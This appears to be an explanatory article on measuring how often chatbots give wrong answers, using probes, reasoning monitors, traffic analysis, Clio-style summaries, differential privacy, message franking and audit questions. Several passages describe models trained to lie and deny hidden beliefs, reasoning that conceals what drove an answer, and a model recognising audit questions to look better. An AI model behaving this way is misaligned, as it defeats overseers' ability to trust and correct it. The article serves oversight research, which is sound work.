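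In another test, the model was asked for 7 + 6 and told to put its answer in square brackets. The true answer was written as "(13)", which broke the instruction, and the false one as "[11]". Nearly all the earlier probes tended to rate the false answers in this test as more truthful, which suggests that the probes were partly measuring whether the model had followed instructions.

Von Klinski and colleagues built a better probe by adding training examples in which the instructions demanded a false answer. Its AUROC was 0.98 on the character test and 1.00 on the bracket test. But they designed the training data to address these particular weaknesses, and they expect that others remain. A pharmacy chain's assistant would be a hard case, because companies routinely give their assistants a character to play and formatting rules to follow.

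### Why confident mistakes are so hard to detect

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) distinguished guesses from mistakes caused by misleading associations the model has learned. A model that has read little about a person called Brenda Johnston may invent her birthplace. Because it has read a great deal about Barack Obama and Chicago, it may also write that he was born there, although he was born in Honolulu.

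The researchers gave 12,293 factual prompts to the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. For each wrong answer, they blocked the path that carries information about the subject to the point where the model writes its answer. If this changed the model's predictions more than it did for the average correct answer, they counted the error as driven by an association. By this measure, 1,406 of the 8,787 wrong answers (about one in six) came from associations, and the others were closer to guesses.

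Detectors based on internal signals recognised the model's guesses fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93. They did much worse on mistakes driven by associations, with AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.69, because the model had produced these in much the same way as its correct answers. After training to decline questions, the model declined 82 percent of those on which it would have guessed, but only 33 percent of those on which an association would have misled it.

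These mistakes are more common on familiar subjects, making up almost 30 percent of the errors on the subjects with the most Wikipedia readers. The experiment used small models and short factual sentences, but the same mistake could easily happen with medicines. Many common tablets contain 500 milligrams, so a model could attach that figure to the wrong drug with no sign of uncertainty.

The probability a model assigns to its own words is no better a guide. *PARALLAX* (2026) found that models gave their invented answers almost the same probability as their well-founded ones, with AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.51 on two test sets, where 0.5 is chance. It also retested several published detectors that read internal states. Five performed close to chance on every test set, and only two were consistently better. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*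 (2025) found that detectors perform close to chance on data unlike their training data, even when the questions have a similar structure.

### Detecting invented facts during an answer

Long answers often mix true and false details, so one score for the whole answer is of limited use. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to score every token as the model writes it, concentrating on names, dates, citations and similar details. Each detail gets the highest score among its tokens, because in a phrase such as "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong.

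The researchers labeled each detail by having Claude search the web and mark whether it found support. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 84 percent of them. In a separate test with planted errors, the system found 81 percent of the errors but also rejected 16 percent of the unchanged details.

The researchers then tested the probes on medical questions from a dataset not used in training. At a threshold that flagged 10 percent of the supported details, the simple probe for Llama 3.3 caught 65 percent of the invented ones. A version that also made small changes to the model caught 71 percent. Semantic entropy, an established method that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, caught 26 percent and required far more computing.

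Obeso and colleagues still consider the probes too unreliable for practical use. When they stopped the model as soon as a token's score passed a threshold, the remaining answers were more accurate, but to reduce errors meaningfully they also had to lose about half of the correct answers. The probes may also miss errors that join two real things incorrectly. For example, a drug and its 500-milligram tablet can both exist when the claim that a patient should take one twice a day is false. The probes also flagged many wrong answers to maths problems, which is some evidence that they detect more than invented details.

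Users could apply these probes without the provider's help. A probe built for one open model worked almost as well on text from another; its AUROC usually fell by only 0.02 to 0.04. If the user saved her Incognito conversation, she or her doctor could run it through an open model on their own computer and check the probe's scores. However, all the probes did worse on text from larger models, possibly because a small model lacks the knowledge to recognise some true details. The largest model in the study had 70 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for answers from the biggest commercial models.

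### Probes in a commercial service

Google has deployed probes in Gemini to detect attempts at hacking, not false answers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best probe was about as accurate as a language model prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A system that combined the two did even better. It used the probe's result when the score was very low or very high, and passed the remaining cases, about 8 percent of the total, to a language model.

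Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, partly because they averaged scores across all tokens. If 20 suspicious tokens score 5 and the other 9,980 tokens in a long document score −1, the average is about −0.99 and the document looks harmless. Probes that used the highest-scoring token or short passage instead did better on long prompts, but they still did little to stop attackers who adapted their prompts to avoid detection.

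Google's experience shows that a provider can run probes on live traffic cheaply. It is weaker evidence that probes could detect falsehoods, because people can usually label a request for hacking help by reading it but may not be able to tell a wrong dose from a right one that way.

Even an unreliable probe could help a provider estimate how often its model is wrong in conversations it can't read. Let *f* be the share of answers that the probe flags, *t* the share of false answers it catches, and *a* the share of true answers it wrongly flags. The error rate is then

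*r* = (*f* − *a*) / (*t* − *a*).

Suppose an enclave reported only that the probe had flagged 13.1 percent of a week's answers about medicines. If the probe catches 72 percent of false answers and wrongly flags 10 percent of true ones, the error rate is (0.131 − 0.10) / (0.72 − 0.10), or 5 percent. This estimate is very sensitive to the rate of wrong flags, and would fall to 1.8 percent if the probe wrongly flagged 12 percent of true answers in real use. To measure that rate properly, the provider would need conversations it could read, perhaps from volunteers. Even without them, a sudden rise in the flagged share after an update would be a good reason to test the new model.

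### Reading the model's written reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Another model can read this text without a probe. Users often can't read it because providers hide it, show only a summary, or return it encrypted so that a customer's software can send it back with the next request. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, give two legitimate reasons for withholding it: competitors could train their own models on it, and it sometimes contains dangerous information.

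A model's written reasoning can reveal a lot about whether its answer is false. In the tests by Cooney and colleagues, a language model that read both the reasoning and the answer had a balanced accuracy of 82 percent on the models trained to lie, far above either probe. The models that treated every user as female wrote in their reasoning that they knew this and should deny it. But the comparison favours this method, because the researchers kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

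*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) distinguishes two properties of a model's written reasoning. Reasoning is faithful if it reflects what caused the answer, and monitorable if a reader can use it to detect bad behaviour. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tested faithfulness by adding hints to multiple-choice questions and looking at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 percent. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that faithfulness also depends on where and how such a cue reaches the model. A good result on one kind of prompt may not carry over to another.

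The written reasoning of the newest models may be less useful to a monitor. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models" and could complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Press reports attributed this to a design that lets the model do more of its reasoning internally. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed that explanation. Google DeepMind also said its Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than earlier models, although it still found the reasoning readable and informative.

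Outsiders can't easily check these statements. Davies and Bearman want developers to report five things about each model: whether qualified outsiders can see the raw reasoning and details of the model's design, how readable the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how much harmful behaviour a monitor misses, and how much seeing the reasoning helps the monitor, compared with watching the model's actions alone. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published only some of this, and most of the figures come from their own private tests.

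The user can get some of the benefit without access to the hidden reasoning by asking the chatbot to show how it arrived at 500 milligrams. If it replies that the dose is 10 milligrams per kilogram and that she weighs 50 kilograms, she can look up the first number and correct the second if it is wrong. The explanation may have nothing to do with how the model produced the dose, but she can still check both numbers.

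## What can be learned without opening the conversation?

Only the provider can put a classifier or a probe inside the channel. A network operator, an auditor or the user's doctor has to rely on other evidence. Encrypted data still has an observable size and timing, companies publish statistics about their users' chats, users can share their own conversations, and anyone can open the app and ask it questions.

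### Packet sizes and timing

Chatbots usually send an answer in small pieces, so that the words appear as the model produces them. TLS hides the words but not the length of each piece, because an encrypted piece is as long as the text inside it plus a small fixed amount. Someone who records the traffic can therefore see the size of each piece and the time between pieces.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether these lists reveal the subject of a conversation. The two Microsoft researchers picked one sensitive subject, the legality of money laundering, and had a language model phrase a question about it in 100 ways. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models, mixed in up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, and recorded the encrypted answers. They then trained classifiers on the sizes and gaps and tested them on 20 phrasings held out of training.

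McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to traffic with 10,000 ordinary conversations for every one about money laundering. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier found a fifth of the money-laundering conversations with no false alarms. For eight of those models, it found half.

The study was too small to establish that false alarms are really that rare. Even if a classifier had raised none on the 11,716 Quora questions, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.026 percent by the rule of three, or 2.6 false alarms per 10,000 ordinary conversations. At that rate, if it caught a fifth of the real cases, only about 7 percent of its flags would be correct. McDonald and Bar Or also advise a conservative reading, but they think real attackers could do better than their own classifiers did, because accuracy rose with more training data and a long conversation gives a classifier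 more evidence than a single answer.

McDonald and Bar Or began warning the providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other companies declined to fix it, and several never replied. OpenAI and Microsoft now add a random amount of filler text to each piece of a response, as Cloudflare had done after an earlier attack of this kind. A provider can also send several tokens at once, or add dummy packets, which typically doubles or triples the traffic. On GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect, each of these three methods lowered the attack classifier's score by only 3.5 to 4.8 points, from about 98 out of 100. On most of the other models they tested, sending five tokens at a time removed most of the risk. They think filler text probably makes the attack impractical for now.

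Even a perfect version of this attack would be nearly useless for checking whether an answer is correct. "250 milligrams" and "500 milligrams" have the same number of characters, so a right dose and a wrong one can produce identical traffic. A hospital might estimate from its own network how often staff ask a chatbot about medicines, but it couldn't tell how often the chatbot misleads them. The attack is also a serious invasion of privacy, because the observer sees which device is connecting, and the person using it hasn't agreed to be observed and probably won't notice.

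### Summaries of many conversations

A provider whose software can read the chats can publish what they have in common. The best-documented system of this kind is Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) described in *Clio*. It works in six steps:

1. Claude reads each conversation and answers a fixed question about it, such as "what is the user trying to do?", leaving out private details.
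2. Another model turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers, and a standard algorithm sorts them into groups.
3. The software discards groups that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. Claude reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
5. Claude checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.
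6. The software arranges the groups into broader categories that an analyst can browse.

The question about the drug might become "asks about the dose of a prescription medicine" and join thousands of others under a heading such as "explain how to take medication". The analyst would see the heading and the size of the group.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented chats whose subjects they knew. It put 94 percent in the right category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

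Anthropic has used Clio to check its own safeguards. Researchers compared Clio's ratings of how worrying each group of conversations was with the flags from Anthropic's safety classifiers. The classifiers wrongly flagged advice on CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and they often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Clio also revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, although none of the individual conversations broke the rules. For this safety work, however, Anthropic switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised employees can trace the results back to accounts.

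Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio cannot find a single case of extreme misuse, because one conversation is too few to form a group, and that it cannot prove that something never happens. It is also poorly suited to finding false answers. An analyst could ask how often users dispute a dose, but if the chatbot wrote 500 milligrams instead of 250 and the user thanked it, the summary would describe an ordinary request for advice.

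Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI models), design studies with it. Each study covered roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, the Stanford team found that people gave Claude consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in more than half of the conversations. Much may therefore depend on Claude's answers, but this finding doesn't measure how many of them were right.

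The outside researchers saw only group descriptions and totals, so they couldn't check whether Claude had sorted a conversation correctly. Anthropic removed one question from the Oxford results because it strongly suspected that bad wording had produced misleading groups. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) also warns that if a researcher asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will always find one. A system used to count wrong answers would therefore need the option to reply "nothing wrong", and the count would still depend on a model's ability to recognise AI mistakes.

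Researchers dispute how well these summaries protect users. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify people from the data Anthropic planned to publish, and failed. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of Clio they ran themselves, using invented medical chats as targets. An attacker who knew a person's age, gender and one symptom, and could add conversations to the data, recovered the person's medical history from up to 65 percent of the chats.

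The two results are compatible because the Imperial team worked only from finished data. Anthropic considers planted conversations possible but impractical, since an outsider would not know when a study was collecting data and most of their conversations would never enter the random sample. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know more about a study's design than other outsiders do. Their attack succeeded on fewer chats as the dataset grew, so 65 percent is too high an estimate for a real study. Still, the attack shows that Clio's privacy depends on how hard such an attack is to carry out, not on a mathematical guarantee.

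### Differential privacy

Differential privacy provides such a guarantee by adding random noise to whatever the system publishes. In its simplest form, it requires that for any possible result

P(result with her conversation) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it),

where ε is a number that the designer chooses. A smaller ε gives more privacy.

Suppose 412 people asked about the drug this week, once each, and the provider publishes the count with noise suited to ε = 1. The published count will be within 3 of the true count about 95 percent of the time, so the provider might report 410. Any number it reports is at most e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as likely with her conversation in the data as without it. If her employer thought there was a 10 percent chance that she was among the 412, the published count could raise that to at most 23 percent.

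The noise barely affects a count of 412 but obscures a count of two, so the method hides rare events even better than Clio does. The guarantee also weakens if one person contributes many conversations. If someone contributes ten, the factor of 2.7 becomes e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which gives that person almost no protection. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) points out that such a user can affect both how a system groups the conversations and the statistics for several groups.

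Liu, Cohen and colleagues at Google (2025) built *Urania*, a system similar to Clio, around this guarantee. It groups the conversations with a differentially private method and adds noise to the counts of common keywords in each group. A language model then writes the summary from those keywords alone. It never receives the conversations, so it cannot leak them. Google has since applied the system to real requests for generated images, as *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) describes.

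Urania still needs someone to hold the readable text. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system in which the text is read only inside enclaves. The user's device encrypts its data and attaches a list of the programs that may process it. A separate enclave holds the decryption keys and releases them only to those programs. A small language model then assigns each item to a category, and only totals with added noise leave the enclaves. Google has used this system to learn what subjects people record with its Recorder app.

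If Meta adopted this design for Incognito Chat, the model could compare each recommended dose with the official prescribing information and publish a noisy weekly count of mismatches. Meta could then estimate how often its chatbot contradicts that information without anyone reading a conversation. The estimate would include the checking software's mistakes, and Meta would have to keep the conversations, or at least the results of the checks, until the count was ready. Cheu and colleagues warn that their system does not yet prevent leaks through side channels such as timing.

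### Reports and donated chats

Users can open a conversation that nobody else can. For example, they can report an Incognito answer to Meta, which Christakis and Swire describe as breaking the encryption for that one exchange. A report can prove that a particular kind of mistake happens, and it gives the provider the actual words to examine. But reports can be a very inaccurate measure of how often mistakes happen.

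Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers and 1 percent are wrong. Users notice a fifth of the wrong answers and report a tenth of those they notice:

1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 200 reports.

The provider sees a problem rate of 0.02 percent, a fiftieth of the true rate. It can't correct for this by multiplying by 50, because it doesn't know the two shares, and both can change. If an update replaced absurd errors with plausible ones, users might notice only a tenth of them. Reports would halve while the number of wrong answers stayed the same, so the update would look like an improvement.

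Users also mostly report obvious errors, such as a restaurant that closed years ago. Their reports are therefore least useful for finding plausible errors, where an expert reviewer would help most.

Donated chats avoid part of this problem, because a volunteer who shares all her conversations also shares the errors she didn't notice. But volunteers may not resemble other users. Anthropic's outside researchers practised on WildChat, a public collection of volunteered conversations, and found that some questions worked well there but produced misleading categories when applied to conversations with Claude. Anthropic attributes this to WildChat's larger share of casual and creative use.

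Researchers can correct for such a tilt if they know what people normally ask about. Suppose that 4 percent of answers about medicines are wrong and 1 percent of all others, and that medicines come up in 2 percent of the donated chats but in 10 percent of real ones. The donated chats would have an overall error rate of 1.06 percent. With the real mix of subjects, it would be

0.10 × 4% + 0.90 × 1% = 1.3%.

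The real mix could come from a system like Clio or Google's enclaves. But the correction assumes that people who donate chats about medicines ask the same sort of questions as those who don't. Someone hiding an illness from her family is unlikely to donate, and she may also leave the most out of her prompts.

A user who reports or donates a conversation chooses how much of her own privacy to give up, but she can also expose other people who haven't agreed to it. For example, a chat about her mother's medicines also reveals her mother's illness.

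### Proving what the chatbot said

A reported or donated chat is only as reliable as the person who hands it over, because anyone can edit a text file or a screenshot. Messaging companies had to solve this problem for abuse reports. If Facebook cannot read encrypted messages, it cannot tell whether someone reporting a threat made it up.

Facebook's solution is message franking. The sender's app computes a tag, a short string, from the message and a fresh random key, then encrypts the message and the key together. Facebook sees only the tag and the encrypted message. It stamps the tag using its own secret key and passes everything on. The recipient's app decrypts the message, checks that the tag matches, and rejects the message if it doesn't. If the recipient reports the message, she sends Facebook the text, the random key and the stamped tag, and Facebook recomputes the tag to confirm the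 text is genuine.

*SoK* (2023), a survey of content moderation in encrypted systems, lists two properties that franking should have. A sender must not be able to send a message that the recipient accepts but cannot successfully report, and a recipient must not be able to forge a message from the sender. According to *Outside Looking In* (2022), franking does not break end-to-end encryption because one of the people in the conversation chooses to reveal the message.

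Early versions of message franking covered only single messages, which can be ambiguous without context. "Do it tonight", for example, could be a threat or a harmless reminder. *Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging* (2025) extends the method to whole conversations, including the order in which participants saw the messages. The survey *SoK* (2022) describes a scheme that lets a victim reveal some messages and keep the rest private.

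If Incognito Chat used franking, the software in the enclave would act as the sender. Meta could then settle the dispute with the woman who claims that its chatbot told her to take 5,000 milligrams, because she would have a stamped tag for that message if, and only if, the chatbot wrote it. But her doctor couldn't check the tag himself, since in Facebook's version of franking only Facebook holds the key that verifies the stamp. He would have to ask Meta, which has an interest in the outcome.

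For ordinary encrypted websites, two protocols, TLSNotary and DECO, let the doctor check the website's answer for himself. Both split the user's copy of the TLS keys between her and a verifier, so she cannot forge the answer undetected. The website does not have to cooperate or change its software, and nobody needs special hardware (*DECO*, 2019).

Suppose the doctor's surgery runs the verifier, and the patient uses an ordinary chatbot in her browser:

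1. Her laptop connects to the chatbot's website. The laptop and the surgery's computer each hold part of the session keys, so neither can create a valid message from the website alone.
2. She types her question. The two computers encrypt it together, using a method that does not show the text to the surgery.
3. The website sends its encrypted answer. Her laptop gives the surgery a commitment to it, which ties her to that text.
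4. The surgery's computer now releases its part of the keys, and she can read the answer. She could also forge one from this point on, but it would not fit the commitment.
5. She reveals the parts she wants the doctor to see, and his computer checks them against the commitment.

The doctor can now be confident that the website sent "500 milligrams, twice a day" in reply to the question she has shown him. He needs to trust only his own computer, the website's certificate and the cryptography, not her or the chatbot company. If she also wanted to convince a court, an independent notary could run the verifier and sign the result.

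If the chatbot saves her conversations, she doesn't need to plan ahead. She can open last night's chat in a new session with the surgery's verifier and prove that the company's website displays it. Incognito Chat keeps no history, so she would have needed to set up the proof before asking. The protocols are also made for standard websites, but Meta's app has its own connection to the enclave. Meta could more simply have the enclave sign a fingerprint of the question and answer together, as the proof-of-guardrail system does. The enclave's current attestation covers the software and the connection but not the answer.

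Selective disclosure is necessary because the browser also sends a login token, which anyone could use to open her account. She may also want to hide questions about other illnesses. But hiding text can change the meaning of the rest. If her hidden first message was "whatever I ask next, reply '500 milligrams, twice a day'", the visible part would be genuine but misleading. The doctor should ask to see everything she and the chatbot wrote in that conversation, except details such as her name, and should be suspicious of long hidden passages.

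A verified transcript gives the doctor what he needs to judge the advice, including whether the patient mentioned her kidneys, but it doesn't show whether 500 milligrams is safe. It also reduces her privacy, because she can no longer deny the conversation to anyone who obtains the proof, whereas she could dismiss a screenshot as fake. An employer or a violent partner could demand the proof from her.

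### Test questions

An auditor can ask a sealed chatbot questions like any other user, as in the tests that identify a model from its answers. To measure accuracy, the auditor asks questions he already knows the answers to and grades the replies.

If the chatbot gets 2 percent of such questions wrong, the probability that 150 tests reveal at least one error is

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95.

At five minutes per answer, a pharmacist could mark all 150 in twelve and a half hours. That many answers is enough to discover that the chatbot makes mistakes with doses, but too few to measure how often. One error in 150 answers is compatible with a true error rate from about 0.02 to 3.7 percent. The auditor would need about 3,000 answers to estimate a 2 percent error rate to within half a percentage point.

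These figures hold only if the system treats his questions like anyone else's. If the provider or the model recognised half of the tests and answered those perfectly, the error rate he could observe would fall to 1 percent, and 150 tests would find an error only 78 percent of the time. With an ordinary chatbot, a provider could recognise an auditor by his account or internet address. Incognito Chat is designed to hide both, but the wording of his questions can still show that they are tests, because an exam question with five possible answers doesn't look like a message from a worried patient.

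His questions must also resemble real ones. A pharmacist would write "What is the maximum daily dose for an adult weighing 45 kilograms with moderate kidney disease?", while a patient might write "can i take 2 of these, still hurts". If the chatbot gets only 0.5 percent of the pharmacist's questions wrong, there is about a 47 percent chance that 150 of them will reveal no errors, and he may conclude that the chatbot is safer than it is. Donated chats can supply realistic wording, and published summaries can show which subjects people ask about most.

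He could also write each question twice, once mentioning the patient's kidney disease and once leaving it out. If the chatbot gives the right dose when the disease is mentioned, but otherwise recommends 500 milligrams without asking about her kidneys, he has found a fault that would be hard to see in a log, because the reviewer wouldn't know about the disease either.

Test questions do not intrude on real users' privacy, since the auditor reads only his own conversations. But he can test only the situations he thinks of. A patient who talks to a chatbot every night for three months may get advice that no single question would bring out. To reproduce it, the auditor would have to keep up a conversation for just as long.
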